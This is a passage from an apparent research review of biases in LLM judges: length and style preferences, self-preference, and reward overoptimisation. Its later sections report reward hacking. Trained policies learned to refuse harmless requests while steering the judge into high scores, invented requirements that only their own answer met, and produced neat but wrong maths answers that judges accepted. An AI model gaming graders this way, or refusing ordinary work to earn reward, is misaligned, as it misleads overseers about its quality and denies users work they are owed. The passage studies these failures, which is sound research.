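| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose every time, while knowledge fell and instruction following changed only within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved with Magpie, so a higher judge score sometimes accompanied a real gain, but the Arena-Hard results alone could not show which qualities had improved. In the earlier stage of training, where models learn from example answers, larger datasets raised all three SOS-Bench scores but not the Arena-Hard score.

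Feuer and colleagues had the judge rate five criteria alongside its overall verdict to find out what it was responding to. They repeated this with four judges and averaged the correlations between each criterion and the overall score. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

These numbers do not prove that style caused the verdicts. A judge that likes an answer for any reason may rate its style highly too, and the high correlation for correctness shows how closely the criteria move together. A second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers themselves. The researchers took the responses of their top-scoring model and altered them in four ways:

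| Change to every response | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

GPT-4o mini, the judge in this experiment, penalized a false claim far less than brevity. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since sarcasm affects the whole response and the factual change affects only one claim. The judge may also have missed some of the false claims, which would be an error in the sense used above, not a bias. Newer judges should catch more of them. On JudgeBench's pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Norman and colleagues measured 67.6% agreement with the labels for GPT-4o mini and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. But catching more errors would not by itself change how a judge treats short answers.

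### Comparing answers at equal length

AlpacaEval's length correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results afterwards. For each model, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's:

log-odds = model term + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

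The model term represents the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The coefficient c measures how strongly length affected the verdicts. The tanh function rises steeply at first, then levels off at 1, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The length term would be zero if both answers were equally long, so the researchers delete it and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

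Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient c of 1.2, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.91 = 0.51, which is a win rate of about 63%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the model was winning only because its answers were longer.

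Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. They also found that a developer could cheat by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, because the regression can then attribute the losses to length and raise the score. This raised the score of one set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of c reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

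The method assumes, as Dubois and colleagues say, that users want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. That is reasonable if the extra length is padding. But the regression measures length only in characters, so if a model's longer answers win because they include a necessary warning or a step the other answers omit, it attributes some of that merit to length and removes it. It also doesn't reward a model for choosing the right length, such as one line for a simple question and a page for a hard one.

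The closer match with Chatbot Arena after the length correction is evidence that the judge had given length more weight than human voters did. The voters may also like longer answers, so the closer match does not show that length should be ignored.

### Which corrections work?

Soumik tested eight corrections to how an LLM judge works against an uncorrected baseline. In the most effective one on a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, the judge reasoned step by step and scored five criteria, then repeated this with the two responses in reverse order. Differing verdicts counted as a tie. Agreement with human labels rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No correction clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

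Higher agreement did not mean less bias. Under the same correction, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 0.49, and none of the corrections reduced length bias in all the judges.

The standard remedy for position bias, judging each pair in both orders, can lower accuracy. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair is scored as a tie, which is always wrong when one answer is better.

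Yin and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning about false authority raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy as a judge from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%. They also asked judges to review their own verdicts for a named bias, which improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. Review worked less well than a warning when the bias came from invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes through review, compared with 62 after a warning. In its reviews, it typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict to have been unbiased.

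Warnings have limits, too. A warning about formatting slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges. Whoever writes a warning must also first decide that the feature should not count. That is easy for an invented citation but harder for length, because a judge warned against long answers may start to penalise thorough ones.

### How a preference becomes a norm

Order bias is an error, because the order in which answers appear has no bearing on their quality. A preference for length is at least partly different, because human raters share it. Markdown seems to fall in between, since judges appear to exaggerate a mild human preference for it. Comparing the grader with people helps to distinguish these cases, because a preference that people don't share is one the grader has added.

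Selecting models by win rate preserves graders' errors and shared tastes. Feuer and colleagues describe a small fine-tuned model that ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard with "verbose, didactic, blandly polite responses to every prompt". If others copy its training method, the style spreads to their models, even though nobody has written that assistants should be verbose and didactic.

A grader that matched people exactly would not prevent this, because policy training with a weak penalty can turn a slight majority preference into nearly universal behavior. If a reward model perfectly learned the 57% human preference for markdown, a policy that started out using markdown half the time would end up using it about 94% of the time with a penalty weight of b = 0.1.

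A grader's errors are easier to correct than the tastes it shares with human voters, if developers look for them. They can detect order bias by swapping the order of the answers, and invented citations by checking the sources. Comparing the grader's choices with human votes will not expose a shared preference. To overrule one, a developer needs another standard, such as a written rule that answers should be no longer than the question requires.

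## Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that prefers its own answer to another model's may be right, because models that judge well often write well too. A high win rate for its own answers is therefore poor evidence that a judge is biased. Self-preference is the rate at which a judge chooses its own answers minus the rate at which a reference standard, such as a panel of people, chooses them. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of pairs and the panel picks that model's answer in 60%, the judge's self-preference is 10 percentage points.

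Those 10 points can hide a good deal of error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the figure into credit the judge has not earned and merit it has failed to recognise:

self-preference = (share of pairs it should lose × rate of choosing itself there) − (share of pairs it should win × rate of rejecting itself there)

Suppose a judge should choose its own answer in 60% of pairs. It does so in 90% of those pairs, but it also chooses its own answer in 40% of the pairs it should lose. It therefore wrongly favours itself in 16% of all pairs (0.4 × 0.4) and wrongly rejects itself in 6% (0.6 × 0.1), which makes its win rate 10 points too high. A second judge that should also win 60% of its pairs could have the same 10-point excess by recognising all its better answers and wrongly choosing itself in 25% of the pairs it should lose. The first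 judge is wrong in 22% of all pairs, and the second in 10%.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures this bias by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer. It subtracts the rank a judge gives its own answer from the average rank that outside judges give it. If outside judges place an answer third on average and the judge that wrote it places it first, the difference is 2. A judge that writes good answers does not look biased just for ranking them highly, but this relies on the outside judges being fair.

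### Recognition and familiarity

In the MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues compared models' win rates under LLM judges with their win rates under human judges. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Claude-v1 also usually chose whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether judges favour their own answers.

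Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They gave each model news summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which ones it had written and which were better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, some to recognise their own summaries and others on unrelated tasks for comparison. A copy's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

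This is better evidence than a correlation among off-the-shelf models, because the researchers deliberately changed how well models recognised their own text. Other explanations are still possible. Training a model to pick out its own text makes it more sensitive to that text's features, which might affect its ratings even if the model makes no judgement about who wrote it. Summaries are also a narrow test, since they differ mostly in wording and in what they include.

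A reader of *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, suggested that a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. To check an answer, a model in effect answers the question again and compares the results. Two runs of one model are more likely to agree than runs of two different models, so a judge will tend to mark its own answers as correct. This explanation works better for questions with definite answers than for summaries.

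Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts each successive word. Judges rated low-perplexity texts higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. Self-preference would then be a side effect of favouring familiar text, because a model usually predicts its own text best.

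Familiarity does not seem to fully explain why judges favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that mark outputs against a rubric, a list of criteria. They measured the ratio of each judge's leniency towards its own outputs to its leniency towards other models' outputs, so 1 means no difference. Among the outputs that were most predictable to the judge, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 1.03 on HealthBench, a medical one. Familiarity could therefore explain most of the bias on the medical tasks but not on the programming tasks.

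Each judge also had to say whether it had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge correctly recognised as its own, and self-preference was weaker for those of its programs it did not recognise. This fits the recognition account, though a judge might also be more likely to claim a program that looks correct to it.

### Correcting for quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference as defined above, using a panel of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference standard. On 100 pairs of answers, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The stronger of two Llama models had a win rate of 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the annotators.

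The correction can reverse a conclusion. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had underrated itself by 2.2 points. Without the correction, Qwen would look slightly biased in its own favour, because the Llama model gave it 50.0%.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more on tasks with verifiable answers. Much of that preference was justified, because their answers were better.

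Even a corrected score depends on the opponent. *Beyond the Surface* uses a logistic formula like the one for reward models. With d for the true difference in quality and s for the bonus a judge gives its own answer, the chance that it chooses itself is:

P(own answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + s)))

If s is 0.5 and the two answers are equally good, the judge chooses its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, an excess of 12 points. If its own answer is much better, with d at 3, the same bias raises the rate from 95% to 97%, an excess of less than 2 points. Two judges' scores are therefore hard to compare unless they faced opponents of similar relative strength.

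Larger models appeared fairer. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did, but for the 14-billion-parameter version the gap was only 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend larger judges. Reasoning models were not necessarily fairer than ordinary ones. The gap was 4.8 points for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 2.6 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was built on the same base model.

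### Bias or uncertainty?

Random choice is a simpler explanation for the very high figure for the smallest Qwen model. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons, as a tiny model's might against a 70-billion-parameter model, it will show an excess of 42 points even with no preference for its own answers.

Roytburg and colleagues devised a control to separate self-preference from uncertainty. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge chose its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and measured again. A judge that is merely unsure should choose the substitute just as often, so only the excess for its own answer counts as self-preference.

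They applied the control to four earlier sets of experiments. One was by Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose published answers and panel verdicts they reused. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Average probability of choosing its own losing answer | Surplus over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
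| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing and had no measurable preference for their own answers. The larger judges made fewer errors, but more of those errors favoured their own answers. In this family, the control therefore reverses the earlier finding that self-preference falls with size. Gemma 2 9B had a surplus of 22.9 points, higher than any of the Qwen judges. On a reading-comprehension test, though, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose their own wrong answers less often than they chose the substitutes.

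The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of previously measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same number for a different quantity, the share of self-preference covered by the results that stayed statistically significant. The individual results are a safer guide. About half remained significant with the control, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

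The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to a rival without being equally bad, and a judge may score its own mistaken answer higher because it would make the same mistake again. This would add to the surplus even if the judge could not identify the answer's author. The cause hardly matters for a leaderboard, but a developer trying to remove the bias needs to know it.

### Twenty judges at equal quality

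In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Three human experts sorted a sample of close cases into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched this rule for 79.8% of pairs.

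Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It judged each pair in both orders, and its own answer counted as chosen only if it won both times. For the baseline, the model judged pairs of other models' answers in the same way, and the researchers recorded how often it chose the answer they had designated in advance. The bias score is the difference between the two rates.

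| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had scores indistinguishable from zero. The term "self-preference" is therefore misleading for many of these judges.

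Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that advanced capability does not reduce the bias, which matches the data, but it went too far in adding that capability can make the bias worse. Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. They also measured how well each judge identified the better answer when two answers differed by at least 2.5 points. Across the 20 models, the correlation between this ability and bias is about 0.17, which could easily be chance. Some judges that did well on this test strongly favoured their own answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well and had the strongest bias against its own.

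This measure may also understate some models' ability. Kimi-K2-Thinking identified the better answer only 51% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 55%, which is surprising for capable reasoning models. They were prompted to reply with a single letter, which may not have suited them.

Yang and colleagues subtract the baseline to eliminate general preferences for style or length. A more serious problem is that this cannot eliminate them fully. A judge that always writes the longest answer and always picks the longer one would choose its own answer in every pair. In pairs of other models' answers, the designated answer is the longer one about half the time, so the baseline would be about 50%. The judge would get a bias score of about 50 points even though it ignores authorship. LongCat's score could partly reflect a similar match between how it writes and which answers it picks.

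The paper's results by task type are unreliable because its figures conflict. It reports a bias of −0.12 for Gemma 3 27B on text generation in one place and 0.117 in another. The overall scores do not depend on that breakdown.

### What a stated author does

In most of these experiments, a judge could infer authorship only from the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the text from the stated author. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated this 30 times per model. The models wrote no prose, so the selections contained no writing style, but they still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

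The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 rated its own selections 0.67 points lower than other models' selections.

After adjusting for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, Chae and colleagues still found a self-preference of 0.18 points across all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same two scores. There was also no significant average preference in a different statistical model that kept all ten judges and let the bias vary between them. But the bias differed greatly between judges, so some may have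 favoured themselves while others did the opposite, as in the study of 20 models.

In a second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised ratings by an average of 0.43 points, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges rated selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own. For six judges, the "own" label raised ratings above the blind rating and the "other" label lowered them below it. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the ratings of selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the ratings of those labelled as another model's.

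Labels also affected ratings of full-length research proposals, but less. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility rating by about 0.1. These results matter most for systems that tell a model it is reviewing its own draft, and less for benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which do not name the author.

### Favour towards relatives

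A judge may also favour answers from another model that was trained on the judge's output. Developers often fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later serves as the judge, it grades answers in a style the student learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguished three ways the judge can be related to the model that generated the training data: they can be the same model, one can be derived from the other, or both can belong to the same model family.

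Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same base model on answers from different stronger models, then had those stronger models judge the copies. Each judge tended to favour the copy trained on its own answers. Since the copies started out identical, this preference must come from the training data. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference, because the model being judged has a different name from the judge and often a different developer, who may not publish the source of its training data.

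In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two different models on the same dataset, and self-preference fell in both. Perhaps the models' answers became more alike, so each judge had less reason to prefer its own.

Evidence that judges favour models from their own family is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that handle images as well as text. Four were based on Qwen models, which gives 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with another Qwen-based model. In nine of these, the judge was biased towards the other model. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, a result of nine or more would occur about 7% of the time. One model from another family, LLaVA, tended to favour its successors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate self-preference from favour towards a family.

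Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, tested models trained to have different characters. Judges with different characters gave different scores to identical stories. They only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family, and they were no better at recognising the character of a model from their own family. For a developer choosing a grader, the difference in scoring standards matters more than the slight favouritism, because a judge can treat every model fairly and still apply values that are not in the written specification.

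### Consequences for selection and training

Self-preference affects comparisons between different developers' models more directly than it affects training. In reinforcement learning, the grader usually compares several answers from the same policy. If the judge is a copy of that policy and adds half a point to every answer it could have written, they all get the same bonus, which cancels out and leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonus does not cancel out when preference data mix answers from several models, or when a researcher uses one company's model to rank that same model against competitors.

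A preference for familiar text would not cancel, because some of the policy's answers are more familiar to the judge than others. Let q be the probability that the judge itself would write a given answer, and suppose its score includes an extra term, c × log(q), where c is the weight it gives to familiarity. The best policy is then:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / b) × q^(c / b) / Z

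Here "reward" means the rest of the score. Training now also moves the policy towards whatever the judge would have written. Suppose c is 0.3, b is 0.1, and the judge is twice as likely to write a flattering review of a business plan as a candid one. The familiarity term then multiplies the odds of flattery by 2³, or 8. This is a calculation from the formula, since none of these studies estimated c, but it shows that a judge could pass on its habits without recognising any answer as its own.

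### Which corrections reduce it?

Hiding the author's name removes the effect of labels with no drawback, but it leaves the effect of whatever the judge can infer from the text. Rewriting the answers removes some of that too. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. But the judge then no longer sees what the models wrote. Making every answer equally pleasant also hides differences in tone, and a written specification may have rules about tone.

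Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority as the verdict. In four models that strongly favoured their own answers, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The judges remained good at recognising clearly better answers.

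Asking the judge to reason step by step is less promising. In the same experiment, this sometimes slightly increased the bias, and Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it helps once they controlled for uncertainty. A larger judge is more accurate, but the Qwen results give no reason to expect its remaining errors to be free of self-preference.

The most direct remedy is to keep a model from judging comparisons that involve itself or related models, and to use several unrelated judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined ten judges and trained a small network to bring their ratings closer to the group's consensus. The network's inputs included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own models ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to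 4% above. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which suggests the judges had moved closer to human preferences as well as to one another.

That improvement depends on the judges having different biases that partly cancel out. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the consensus will be biased towards them too, and *UDA* warns that its method could then reinforce the preference. Bringing every judge closer to the average can also make an unusually accurate judge slightly worse.

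## What happens when training maximises a grader's score?

The bias tests in the previous sections used fixed sets of answers. In training, the policy keeps moving towards whatever scored well, including answers that the grader overrates. The score can then go on rising while quality stops improving or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. To measure it, they need a second measure of quality that the training does not use.

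### The gold-reward experiments

Human judgement would be the obvious second standard, but tracking quality over a whole training run takes a great many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. The study defined the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

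The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, where the proxy picks one of the policy's n answers. The KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones has an exact formula:

KL = log(n) − (n − 1) / n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Gao and colleagues used the square root of the divergence, d, as their measure of how far optimisation had gone. The gold score, set to zero for the unoptimised policy, followed a simple curve:

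gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, and b is not the penalty weight from earlier sections. The constant a describes how quickly selection improves the answers at the start, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.1. The gold score rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls back to zero at d = 10, so selecting that hard brings no net gain. The proxy's score rises throughout. These numbers only illustrate the shape, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing the best of roughly 200 billion answers. With a worse proxy, b might be 0.25, and the peak would come at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers.

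Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × log(d))

This curve also rises and falls, but more gradually. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

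Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The KL penalty, the standard safeguard in policy training, limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but gave no other measurable protection. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

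Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Why more selection can make answers worse

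*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions. Just as the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the proxy overrated. The proxy is likely to overrate the chosen answer by more when there are more answers to choose from.

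Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose each proxy score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy are then 2 points above the mean in true quality, on average. A higher proxy score therefore still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score decline, so the proxy's errors can't all have been of this kind. The proxy may have rewarded a feature that goes with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones. For example, a slightly longer answer may well be more complete, but one ten times as long is probably padded.

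Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true score in best-of-n selection either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, which also allows steady improvement. Once the true score has risen and started to fall, increasing n further will not raise it again. Their remedy, called hedging, is to select less aggressively and stop near the turning point. Finding that point requires true scores for a sample of answers, so hedging also needs a reference standard.

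Collecting more preference data moves the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve of quality. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and the best a policy can do with it is to pick the best answer covered. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 × log N) standard deviations above the average. The achievable improvement is therefore roughly proportional to:

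√(the smaller of log(M) and KL)

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles its logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Letting the policy move further from the base model without collecting more data achieves nothing once the divergence exceeds log(M), and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Like Gao and colleagues, they could treat the gold model's scores as the truth because nothing in the experiment could contradict those scores.

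### A gold judge that failed

In an experiment with LLM judges, even the gold-standard judge was exploitable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against than judges that score directly. Their gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 using a prompt that stressed precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and avoiding harm. The prompt also had a rule against answers written to manipulate the judge, because such answers had appeared in preliminary runs.

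The researchers used about 164,000 of these verdicts to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges had up to 14 billion parameters and learned to predict only the score. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion and first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and scores, then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

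Training against the non-reasoning judges reproduced the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Neither did adding a KL penalty or giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge.

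With the two larger reasoning judges (4 and 8 billion parameters), the gold judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. By the standards of the earlier experiments, this would count as success.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 of the answers, all from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. In every one, the policy had learned to refuse an ordinary request, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to add text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. They rewrote the prompt for the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, several times to target this trick, but it still gave the answers high scores.

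The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard v2, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the section with hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned a related trick, adding made-up requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not.

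The Qwen policies did much worse on the benchmark, so an exploit this effective may depend on the starting model. The study also did not have people rate the answers systematically, but a refusal to write a harmless essay is plainly a bad answer, including under the judge's instructions, which asked for helpfulness. The policy followed the scores where they departed from the written instructions, which is the first condition for a grader to be the de facto specification. The leaderboard ranked the policy among the best available models for creative writing, so the second condition, that the departure persists, failed only because the researchers read the answers.

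### Wrong answers that look right

Solutions to maths problems can be checked against known answers, which a policy cannot change by being persuasive. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with numerical answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four solutions to each training problem and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO trained it to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results afterwards.

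Zhou also suppressed the policy's reasoning by requiring a short answer in a fixed format. This kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to grade. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic but few tricks. When Zhou ran the same training but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO or the data.

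### How large can the gap be?

Zhou's measure of the problem is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let c be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Accepted answers are either correct and not rejected, or wrong and accepted by mistake:

acceptance = c × (1 − m) + (1 − c) × f

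Subtracting c gives the gap:

gap = (1 − c) × f − c × m

The gap can't exceed 1 − c, the policy's error rate, and reaches it when the judge accepts every wrong answer (f = 1) and rejects no correct one (m = 0). In one of Zhou's runs, the trained policy's judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of correct ones. At an accuracy of c = 0.20, the formula gives a gap of 0.8 × 0.906 − 0.2 × 0.035, or about 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.80.

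In this form, the bound is true by arithmetic, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers. If c is instead the accuracy before training, an experiment could refute the bound, because it then assumes that training against the judge does not make the policy less accurate. The table gives the gap Zhou measured after training in four settings.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Measured gap |
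|---|---|---|---|
| 4B policy, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8B policy, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4B policy, reasoning allowed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B policy on TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

A grader is therefore easiest to exploit on tasks the policy usually gets wrong. Developers have the most reason to train on these tasks, because the policy has the most to learn from them.

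### Why adding judges did not help

A common proposal is to use several judges and reward only the answers that all of them accept. Zhou had a Llama judge and a Gemma judge mark the same answers as the Qwen judge. Before training, all three accepted 44% of the wrong answers. After training, all three accepted 55% in one run and an average of 65% over three runs, although the training had not used the Llama or Gemma judge.

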